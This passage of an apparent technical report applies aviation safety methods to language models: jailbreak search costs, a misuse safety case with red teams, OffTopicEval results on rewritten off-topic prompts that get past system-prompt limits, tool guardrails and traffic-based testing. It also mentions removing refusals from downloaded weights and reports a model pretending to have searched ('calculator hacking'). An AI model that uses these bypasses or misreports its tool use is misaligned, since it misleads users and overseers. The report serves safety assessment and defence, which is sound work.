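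That inference is a little too strong. If the search cost $14,200 and each dollar had the same independent chance of success, the search would fail 37% of the time against a model with an average cost of success of exactly $14,200. The 95% lower limit on the average cost is about $4,700, which is still 17 times the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this limit applies only to searches like FAR.AI's, and FAR.AI calls its own standard a minimum. The developers of the two successful models had also probably defended against many of the public techniques that the search used.

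### Guarantees against every small change

The most direct repair is to replace the average over inputs with a guarantee that covers every input in some set. A developer chooses a size $\varepsilon$ and proves that

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ gives a wrong answer}\bigr]\le\eta.$$

For all but a share $\eta$ of starting inputs, no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can then cause an error, however long anyone searches. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) shows how to convert an accurate classifier into one with this kind of guarantee. On the concentric spheres, the guarantee covers smaller changes than the best possible classifier could withstand.

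In this formula, the attacker chooses the change $x'-x$, but the starting input $x$ still comes from $P$. An attacker who can also choose the starting input can look for one in the unprotected share $\eta$. Some methods avoid this by checking each input as it arrives and rejecting any they cannot certify, but they reject more inputs as a result.

A larger difficulty is defining the set. For the runway detector, $\varepsilon$ might allow each pixel to change by 1% of its range. That covers faint noise, but a white line painted across the runway changes some pixels by far more. For text, a developer could prove that no typing error or synonym from a fixed list changes the answer. But users can make changes that aren't on the list, and a set containing every rewording of a request would be about as hard to define as the request's meaning.

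Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. A filter that blocked every answer would seem to be an exception, but it would not be useful. The proof does not show how to find the prompt, and Vassilev concludes that defenders should aim to make finding one take more resources than attackers have.

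### Naming the attacker's effort and access

Even if some input will always get past a model's safeguards, the developer can state how much work it takes to find one. Safe makers already rate doors by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with specified tools. A developer could similarly define a language model's operating domain by the attacker as well as the requests. The developer might state that the safeguards withstand one person with ordinary paid access, no copy of the model's weights, and 30 hours.

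A statement of a language model's operating domain has to specify how users can access the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, anyone who can download a model's weights can, with few resources, remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitors around it, and the developer cannot patch the copy afterwards. Testing a claim through a website therefore doesn't show whether it holds for the same model when users can download it.

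An important difference from safes is that the second person to use a published jailbreak may need only to paste it, while each burglar has to spend the 15 or 30 minutes again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to use, along with what the attacker gains and over how wide a range of tasks. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

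Developers can also make the search slower. If a provider bans an account after 100 suspicious attempts, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker has about a 1% chance per account and needs about 69 accounts for an even chance of success. If identity checks mean that each new account takes a day's work to create, the search takes more than two months instead of an afternoon of automated queries. This works only if the provider recognises the failed attempts and can tell that the new accounts belong to the same person, and it would not delay a group of 69 people with one account each.

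Bans and rate limits restrict how much users can search for inputs that fail, and rapid patching shortens the time during which they can use the ones they find. A patch removes few undiscovered failures and, like any retraining, may introduce new ones.

### A safety case built on effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these measures into a single argument. A hypothetical developer wants to show that a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk when its safeguards are in place. The developer estimates how long a person would need to get harmful requests answered, instead of the probability that a harmful input arrives.

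Experts first write a representative set of such requests. A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get the system to answer these requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours each person has spent. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer leaves them open. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the red team's hours for each ban its members would have received.

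The next step turns time into risk. Without safeguards, a novice who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days to get through $r$ of them. With safeguards, the same progress takes an extra time $E(r)$. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of causing the harm after $t$ days without and with safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

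The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of people who try each year, $D$ is the damage from each success, and $f_T$ describes how long they are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

Suppose a novice using a model without safeguards has a 10% chance of success after 60 requests, at 2 a day, and that getting past safeguards would add a day to each request. The novice then needs 90 days instead of 30 to reach the same 10% chance. If 40% of those who try would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the safeguards cut the number who get that far by a factor of eight. The whole reduction comes from people who give up, because those who persist can still get the same answers.

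The calculation no longer holds if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because $E(r)$ then falls to almost zero for everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate that event. In their example, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, since novices need weeks or months to use the answers. A developer who commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month would therefore act in time. One month would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days and a handful of requests, and they leave such cases unsolved.

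The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Its estimates of how many people would try, and for how long, come from expert judgement. The argument covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

This argument also depends on sampling. The requests have to be representative, and the red team has to be more capable on average than the attackers it stands for. The developer now samples people instead of inputs, and the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the two-stage classifiers show how such a sample can fall short. The time an attacker needs to find a failing input is still a better quantity to estimate than the probability of such an input, because a determined attacker can choose even a very improbable input but has limited time.

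A developer can avoid most of this problem if the model is incapable of causing harm even when a jailbreak succeeds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the argument that a model meets this condition an inability safety case, as opposed to one that relies on mitigations. An inability case requires tests of what the model can do with its safeguards off, and it applies only until a more capable model replaces the one tested.

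### Can security stay separate from safety?

ISO 21448 and the first issue of ED-324 leave out deliberate attacks. ISO and SAE International cover cybersecurity for road vehicles in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

Dividing the work between security and safety engineers makes sense where attackers have to break into a system to change its inputs. Security engineers keep strangers away from an aircraft's cameras and data links. If they succeed, safety engineers only have to consider inputs shaped by weather, traffic and honest mistakes, and can rely on the failure rate measured on a representative sample. The division works less well for cameras on public roads, since anybody can put tape on a stop sign without touching the car.

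A user can attack a public language model without breaking into anything, by typing into the same text box as everyone else. The attacker's text may be identical to what a student or a journalist would write. Security engineers can still protect the weights, check identities and restrict what the model can do with a user's files, but they cannot exclude everyone who is searching for failures. The safety analysis therefore has to include those users.

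A developer can separately measure the error rate for users who are not searching for failures and the effort it takes to force a particular failure. The developer can estimate the error rate from a sample of those users' requests. Combining the two measurements into one failure rate would require knowing how many users are searching and how long they will persist, and a developer cannot learn either from testing the model.

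## Defining and enforcing a domain for a single-purpose language model product

A company that builds a language model product for a single purpose can choose its users, documents and tools. Engineers can specify these choices precisely, so such a product is the most favourable case for applying the aviation procedure to language models. Suppose an airline wants an assistant that answers mechanics' questions about the maintenance manual for one type of aircraft. Software searches the manual and passes the most relevant pages to a language model, which writes an answer with links to those pages. Stoppa (2025), in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, proposes a related use of language models, helping engineers trace data across large sets of certification documents.

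### An ODD for each application

The idea of giving a general model a separate ODD for each use comes from Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it reappeared as a preprint in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess all its risks together. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She therefore considers it unproductive to assume that assessors must first evaluate a model for "all conceivable tasks". The airline would assess its maintenance assistant, and a bank using the same model would assess its own application.

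Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age or language, and the organisation's assets. Assessors look for hazards that arise from combinations of entries in these categories. For the maintenance assistant, an assessor who combines "end user", "input data" and "language" might identify a risk that a question in Hindi retrieves the wrong page and leads a mechanic to overtighten a bolt.

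These categories work more like the prompts in UL 4600 than like an aviation ODD. They help an assessor think of hazards, but an entry such as "age" or "input data" does not determine whether a given request is inside the domain. For one application, choosing one main entry from each of the other four categories gives 6,384 combinations, so a team would have to skip most of them or consider them only briefly. Khlaaf ranks hazards by severity and likelihood but leaves how to estimate likelihood to later research.

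An aircraft's design limits what it can do, while a general language model can still write poems and computer code after the airline has declared it a maintenance assistant. The comparison with aircraft may therefore be too generous to language models. This is a reason to enforce the ODD, and doesn't count against writing one for each application. A car with a motorway-only feature can also physically drive into a town, and engineers respond by making the feature detect when it leaves its ODD.

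A better objection is that separate assessments could miss weaknesses that many products share because they use the same model. Developers could reduce this problem by sharing test results for the model and separately assessing only how each product uses it, much as aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft.

### The domain of the maintenance assistant

Under EASA's procedure, the airline would start with the operational domain of the whole system.

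| Element | Maintenance assistant | Does the aviation method carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Mechanics who have logged in and opened a work order | Yes, the login enforces it |
| Languages | Questions in English or Hindi, manual in English | Mostly, though some questions mix the two |
| Documents | Current manual and parts catalogue for one aircraft type | Yes, software can check the type and revision |
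| Permitted tasks | Find a procedure, quote a limit, explain a term, list parts | Only as a description in words |
| Tools | Search, open a page, look up the aircraft on the work order | Yes, the developer decides which tools exist |
| Fallback | Decline, offer a keyword search, refer the mechanic to the engineering department | Yes |

The engineers then refine this into an ODD for the constituent, which consists of the search software, the model and the code that displays answers. The model receives manual pages and earlier messages as well as the latest question, so the constituent's ODD must limit the number of pages and the length of the conversation. These parameters come from the design, as blur and contrast do for a camera.

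The model's own domain may be even smaller than the constituent's. If the model can read text but not wiring diagrams, the constituent has to recognise questions about wiring and display the diagram without using the model to interpret it. The take-off system needed a second function below sea level for the same reason.

The categories that Kaakai and colleagues defined for aviation data also apply to many requests.

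| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Nominal | A mechanic asks for the torque of the nose-wheel axle nut |
| Edge case | The same question comes at the end of the longest conversation allowed |
| Outlier | A mechanic asks for help with a resignation letter |
| Inlier | A clerk has mistyped the aircraft's registration, so an ordinary question retrieves pages for another variant |
| Novelty | Another company has modified the landing gear, so the manual's answer no longer applies |

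Edge cases in this sense exist only for parameters with numerical limits, such as conversation length, and not for topics, which have no highest or lowest value. EASA's alternative definition, which treats edge cases as rare situations, works for topics, but the airline would need to know how often mechanics ask about each topic.

The novelty case applies fully here, because the question about the modified landing gear may be worded exactly like an ordinary one. Once the engineers realise that modifications matter, the software can check the aircraft's maintenance records before each answer.

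The team can also count coverage, since 40 manual chapters, four tasks and two languages give only 320 combinations to test. But mechanics can word a question in more ways than the team can test, and a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence about the others. The count therefore shows whether the team has neglected Hindi questions about hydraulics, but it does not measure how well the assistant answers them.

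### When appearance and purpose differ

The row for permitted tasks causes most of the difficulty, because software cannot measure what a user is asking for the way it measures altitude. A mechanic might write, "We're out of the specified nose-gear bolts. Which main-gear bolts will fit?" Almost every word could appear in a permitted question, but the mechanic is asking for approval to depart from the manual, which only the engineering department can give. Another mechanic might write, "It hisses when I pump it, is that normal?" This contains no technical terms and might look like small talk, but on a work order for a hydraulic hand pump it is probably an ordinary question about the manual.

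Requests outside the product's domain cannot be detected by checking whether they are unfamiliar to the model. A runway detector has often had little training relevant to images from outside its domain. A language model asked for a resignation letter will probably write a good one, because such requests are ordinary relative to its training text even though they are out-of-distribution relative to mechanics' questions.

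People who write tests can also draw the boundary inconsistently. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes two nearly identical questions in a benchmark for customer-relations software, both asking whether recent discussions showed that a potential customer was "qualified". The benchmark counted answering one as a privacy violation and expected an answer to the other. A model could not have learned the intended rule from the wording of the questions.

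### OffTopicEval

Developers usually enforce a product's domain by describing it in the system prompt, the instructions that a language model receives before the user's messages. The model then has to apply the description itself. Aviation has no close counterpart, because the runway detector does not receive its ODD as an input.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt specified the assistant's purpose, allowed and forbidden behaviour, a fallback answer and rules for resisting manipulation. They tested the prompts on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed models.

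Each assistant received 50 permitted questions, which the team generated with a language model and three people checked. It also received 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In a harder test, a Llama model rewrote each off-topic question to look relevant to the assistant. For the maintenance assistant, a school algebra problem might become a calculation about hangar equipment. A second model classified 98.6% of the rewritten questions as preserving the original content.

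These are some of the results in English.

| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions accepted | Rewritten off-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
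| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

The 12 open-weight models in the main comparison accepted, on average, 30% of plain off-topic questions and 74% of rewritten ones. (The paper's introduction gives a failure rate of 70.72% on rewritten questions for three large models, but that figure is the increase over plain questions. The actual failure rate is about 83%.) All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

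Lei and colleagues combine acceptance of permitted questions and refusal of off-topic ones into a single score. The score gives plain and rewritten off-topic questions equal weight, so it does not estimate how often a model will fail in use. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 requests to the maintenance assistant are off-topic, and the model has GPT-5's error rates. The assistant would wrongly refuse about 93 permitted questions. It would accept about 3 of the off-topic requests if all 200 were plain, and about 73 if they all resembled the rewritten ones. The airline therefore needs to know how its mechanics phrase off-topic requests as well as how many they make.

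The results also differ greatly between assistants. Llama-3.3 refused only 4% of rewritten questions on average, but 69% as the human-resources assistant, according to a separate table. Once it had accepted one rewritten question in that role, it refused only 3% of later rewritten questions, and its refusal rate for plain ones fell from almost 100% to 53%. Four other models also became much more likely to accept rewritten questions after a first mistake. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

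Reasoning before answering did not reliably help either. Across the seven Qwen models tested both ways, average refusal of plain off-topic questions fell from 70% to 50% with reasoning. Average refusal of rewritten questions rose from 17% to 23%, although Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models especially vulnerable to them. Results for rewritten questions varied widely, as refusal rose from 24% to 93% in one model and fell from 17% to 4% in another.

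Lei and colleagues argue that a model which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control of its boundaries and may fail in more serious ways. They cite Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled, but that customer had asked about fares, which was well within the chatbot's purpose. A maintenance assistant can refuse every algebra problem and still give the wrong torque value, so testing whether it refuses off-topic questions covers only part of what the airline needs to know.

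### Two changes to the prompt

Lei and colleagues tested two short instructions added after the user's question. Q-ground tells the model to reduce the question to its simplest form and then respond to that. P-ground tells it to forget the preceding text, concentrate on the system prompt and then respond. These are the results in English.

| Model | Rewritten off-topic accepted: original prompt | With Q-ground | With P-ground | Permitted accepted: original prompt | With Q-ground | With P-ground |
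|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 95.8% | 62.9% | 14.6% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 76.1% | 26.7% | 3.2% | 84.6% | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 81.8% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 73.7% | 92.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 25.5% | 26.6% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 29.4% | 6.2% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 56.6% |

P-ground worked very well for Llama and Qwen and barely reduced their acceptance of permitted questions. With Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite, the assistant refused around half of the questions it was supposed to answer. The effect can also vary by language. P-ground slightly increased Mistral's acceptance of permitted questions in English but cut it from 67% to 19% in Hindi. An airline that tested only in English would have missed that the assistant was nearly useless to mechanics who write in Hindi.

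The team tested both instructions against the original rewriting method, so the results do not show how well the instructions would work against someone who adapts to them. Lei and colleagues also report that another, undisclosed rewriting got leading closed models to answer coding questions outside their domain. They call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

### Checks outside the model

The airline can add a topic classifier, which reads each request and estimates the probability that it is about maintenance. Engineers can train one on labelled examples or use another language model as the classifier. A trained classifier has the same weakness as an "anything else" category in an image classifier, because it learns what is off-topic from the examples that somebody collected. It may reject exam questions and resignation letters but accept the request to substitute bolts, which is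 clearly about maintenance.

A nearest-neighbour score, like those for images, can also be applied to a text's embedding, the vector that a network produces for it. The check rejects a request that is too far from every known permitted one. It needs no off-topic examples, but it measures similarity of wording and subject rather than whether a request is permitted. Lei and colleagues plotted off-topic mathematics questions and permitted questions for the medical scheduler, and found that the centre of the off-topic group moved towards the permitted group after rewriting. This only weakly suggests that rewriting would also defeat an embedding check, because the plot reduces the data to two dimensions and can distort distances.

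OffTopicEval measures models that follow written instructions, and doesn't give error rates for either of these checks. The airline would have to measure those rates on its own requests, including off-topic ones phrased like maintenance questions. It would also have to test each check in Hindi.

### Rules on tools and arguments

Developers have much firmer control over what a model can do than over how it interprets a request. A model acts by calling tools, which are functions that take arguments such as a page number or an aircraft's registration. Ordinary code can inspect each call and block it if it breaks a rule. Hong and colleagues call such code a symbolic guardrail, as opposed to a check that depends on another model's judgement.

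A review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools, found that 61% stated no requirements on the agent's behaviour and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Five gave general rules that were verifiable, and all five were for agents with a limited purpose. A fixed purpose and a short list of tools make it feasible to write the rules in advance.

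Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements for an airline booking agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), mostly with simple checks. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the user who asked. The proportion was only 60% for the medical-records agent, and a language model had written those requirements because the original benchmark had none.

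Next, they ran the agents with and without the rules. In every run, the model also had the full policy in its prompt.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | With rules | Tasks completed, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline booking | GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
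| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | | |

The zeros follow from the design, because the code rejects every call that breaks one of the rules and the test counts only violations of those rules. The rates without rules may be somewhat too high, because the test also counted a run as a violation if the model could not supply the information needed for a check.

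Blocking calls did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The number showed a statistically clear increase for the in-car assistant and the medical-records agent, but not for airline booking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call returns an error message, which lets the model try a permitted action next.

For the maintenance assistant, the code could restrict searches to current documents for the aircraft on the work order. It should take the registration from the work order rather than from the model, which could supply the wrong one. The developer could also leave out any tool for signing off work or ordering parts. A mechanic might still get the model to generate a false sign-off message for a repair, but the airline's records would not change.

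These rules do little to control the text of an answer, because a model needs no tools to write a resignation letter or recommend a substitute bolt. Hong and colleagues found that code could not enforce requirements about tone, common sense or unsupported information. The maintenance assistant's most important requirement, to answer only from the manual, is in the last group.

Engineers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a narrower one that code can check. For instance, the software could copy every torque value from the manual and block any other number in the answer. This would prevent the model from inventing a value, but the assistant could still show the torque for the wrong bolt. The mechanic would have to open the linked page to notice the mistake.

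### What EASA says about language models

The airline could follow EASA's method for defining a domain, but EASA has not yet adopted guidance that covers the model itself. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) includes hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit logic or statistical methods. The Concept Paper places language models in this category, which is slightly odd because a language model on its own is a deep neural network, and the roadmap's diagram uses language processing as an example of deep learning. The category fits the maintenance assistant better if the product includes a knowledge base and explicit rules.

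The difficulty would remain even if the model were treated as ordinary machine learning. Language models learn largely from unlabelled text, and Issue 02 has only an initial set of objectives for unsupervised learning. EASA will initially accept unsupervised models only at assurance level D, partly because methods for bounding their generalisation are less mature. A torque value that could contribute to a serious failure may require more assurance than level D provides, unless another check would catch the error.

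The proposed rules also leave the question open. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA expects to extend the framework later to hybrid approaches and generative models. EASA's 2026 announcement of Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper doesn't mention language models, but an unofficial essay on the website mefby, apparently about that draft, reports that the draft explicitly includes generative language models. Even if it does, the airline will have to wait for the final text to know which objectives apply to its assistant.

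## Defining a general-purpose language model's domain by its traffic

A provider that can't list the conditions in which its language model operates could define the operating domain from recorded use, as whatever people send to the model, in the proportions in which they send it. The airline could describe its maintenance assistant in a table, but the developers of ChatGPT or Claude can't do this because people use a single text box to plan weddings, fix programs and ask about rashes. Khlaaf's proposal of a separate ODD for each application doesn't help here, because the product has no single application.

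Defining the domain by traffic treats it as an input distribution. The provider can estimate a failure rate from random samples of its own logs, without having to write down the probability of every possible message. Like a boundary drawn from flight records, the domain describes actual use rather than safe use, so it will include some requests that the provider would rather not receive.

### Drawing the sample

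*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider can sample conversations without reading them. The researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that each conversation counted only once. They saw only the messages' categories, which a language model assigned after software had removed personal information. The model used up to ten earlier messages as context for each one.

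A provider could draw a test sample the same way, run a new model on it, and use another model to look for failures in the answers.

For privacy and other reasons, Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. A larger sample would not fill these gaps. If the excluded conversations made up 5% of traffic, a provider that found no failures in the rest could guarantee only that the overall failure rate was below about 5%. The true rate is probably far lower, but people who opt out or delete a conversation may ask about more sensitive matters than average.

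The provider also has to choose a reference period, because use varies with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on how people use Claude, found that the share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before US tax returns were due, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in the autumn would probably contain too few tax questions. Anthropic used seven-day samples in its earlier reports but switched to continuous sampling for this one. A sample covering a whole year includes every season, but its oldest messages come from a product that has since changed.

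### What people ask, and how fast it changes

These are approximate shares of consumer ChatGPT messages from Chatterji and colleagues. The last row is the remainder.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
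| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

Traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Most of the increase in that share came from existing users changing how they used the model, rather than from new users.

The total variation distance between the two years, calculated from the table, is about 0.19, which happens to equal the distance between airports A and B. The real distance is at least as large, because the table doesn't show changes within topics. A provider can correct for changes in the mix of topics by weighting its results by topic, as the developer of the runway detector did with fog.

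Claude's use also shifted between November 2025 and February 2026, when coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the Claude website and personal use rose from 35% to 42% (Anthropic, March 2026). Some students were on winter break, and new sign-ups brought more casual users. Traffic on the website also changed partly because programmers were moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

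The mix also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of four countries with the same title as the earlier paper, found that Brazil had the highest share of health and self-care questions and the lowest share of programming, while Pakistan had the highest share of translation. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, so testing only in English would leave out the main language of most users.

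### Watching for drift

After release, the provider can compare new traffic with the reference sample. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes two comparisons for a model's responses, and both would also work for the topics people ask about. If $\hat p_t$ is the distribution estimated in period $t$ and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, the provider can track

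$$D(\hat p_t,\hat p_{t-1}) \quad\text{or}\quad D(\hat p_t,\hat p_0).$$

Comparing each period with the previous one can miss slow change. Writing lost 12 points in a year, or about 1 point a month. An alarm set at 2 points would never go off if the provider compared each month with the one before, but it would go off in the third month if the provider compared each month with the original sample.

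When data are scarce, the framework groups similar interactions into classes and treats all interactions in a class as equivalent, which can hide changes within a class. For example, if users who asked about sleep begin asking how to stop taking a medicine, the share of health questions stays the same, but a wrong answer becomes more dangerous.

OpenAI already publishes a regular series of this kind, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. It omits organisations' accounts and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

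### A million prompts without a failure

Suppose a provider runs a new model on 1,000,000 randomly sampled prompts and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. At a billion prompts a day, that allows

$$\frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 3{,}000\ \text{failures a day}.$$

The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that it is lower than 3,000. To reduce the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need to test 3 billion prompts without a failure, which is three full days of traffic. A bound of 3,000 failures a day might be a good result for wrong recipe quantities but a terrible one for instructions that help somebody commit mass murder.

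This calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises to 3,750 a day. If it also raises one false alarm per 10,000 answers, it will flag about 100 of the million, and someone has to decide whether those are real failures without violating users' privacy.

Khlaaf objects to assessing software with methods designed for random hardware failures, because software fails systematically, from causes in its design. That objection doesn't apply to the estimate here, because the randomness comes from the choice of prompts and the model's own random choices of words, not from wear. But she is right that such methods reveal little about causes, so an engineer can't tell from a rate of 3 in a million what to fix.

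### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A pass or a fail is a crude measurement of a language model, because the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A sample with no failures can still contain prompts with elicitation probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and the pattern among the highest probabilities gives some indication of what a larger sample would contain.

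Let $q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores the share of prompts above $\psi$ follows a simple rule:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b, \qquad a<0.$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Solving for the probability gives

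$$q(n)=\exp\left(-C\,n^{-k}\right), \qquad k=-\frac{1}{a},\quad C=e^{b/a}.$$

So $-\ln q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives 1 in a million for $q(100)$ and 1 in 10,000 for $q(1{,}000)$. Then $-\ln q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase in $n$.

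| Prompts | $-\ln q(n)$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

The result is sensitive to the few values it is based on. If $q(1{,}000)$ were 1 in 20,000 instead, the last forecast would be 1 in 38.

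If the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$, drawn from the sample and the forecast tail. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

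The forecasts were still wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. These large errors were mostly in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where they may matter less. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than sampling many answers but misses other ways of giving the same information.

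The method assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, so only their number changes. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but they did not test the method under a distribution shift or against attackers who adapt. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a sample of 1,000 prompts to a billion prompts a day would require extrapolating by six.

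### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

OpenAI already tests unreleased models on recorded traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same graders check real traffic, so OpenAI can compare its forecast with what happened.

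The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

The replay forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates were closer than a forecast of no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better on the preregistered overall score. A no-change forecast does well when rates change little. Where the rate changed by at least half, the replay forecast was closer in 8 of 11 categories. The team fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes but after GPT-5.4's release, and later corrected errors in the data used for comparison.

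The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, much like testing a runway detector in a simulator that does not reproduce its camera.

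Williams and colleagues also used software to search about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and it found none. They assumed the search would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, which lets them rule out new kinds more common than about 0.003% of answers. At a billion answers a day, a kind just below that limit would still occur nearly 30,000 times daily. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

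### New models and prices change the traffic

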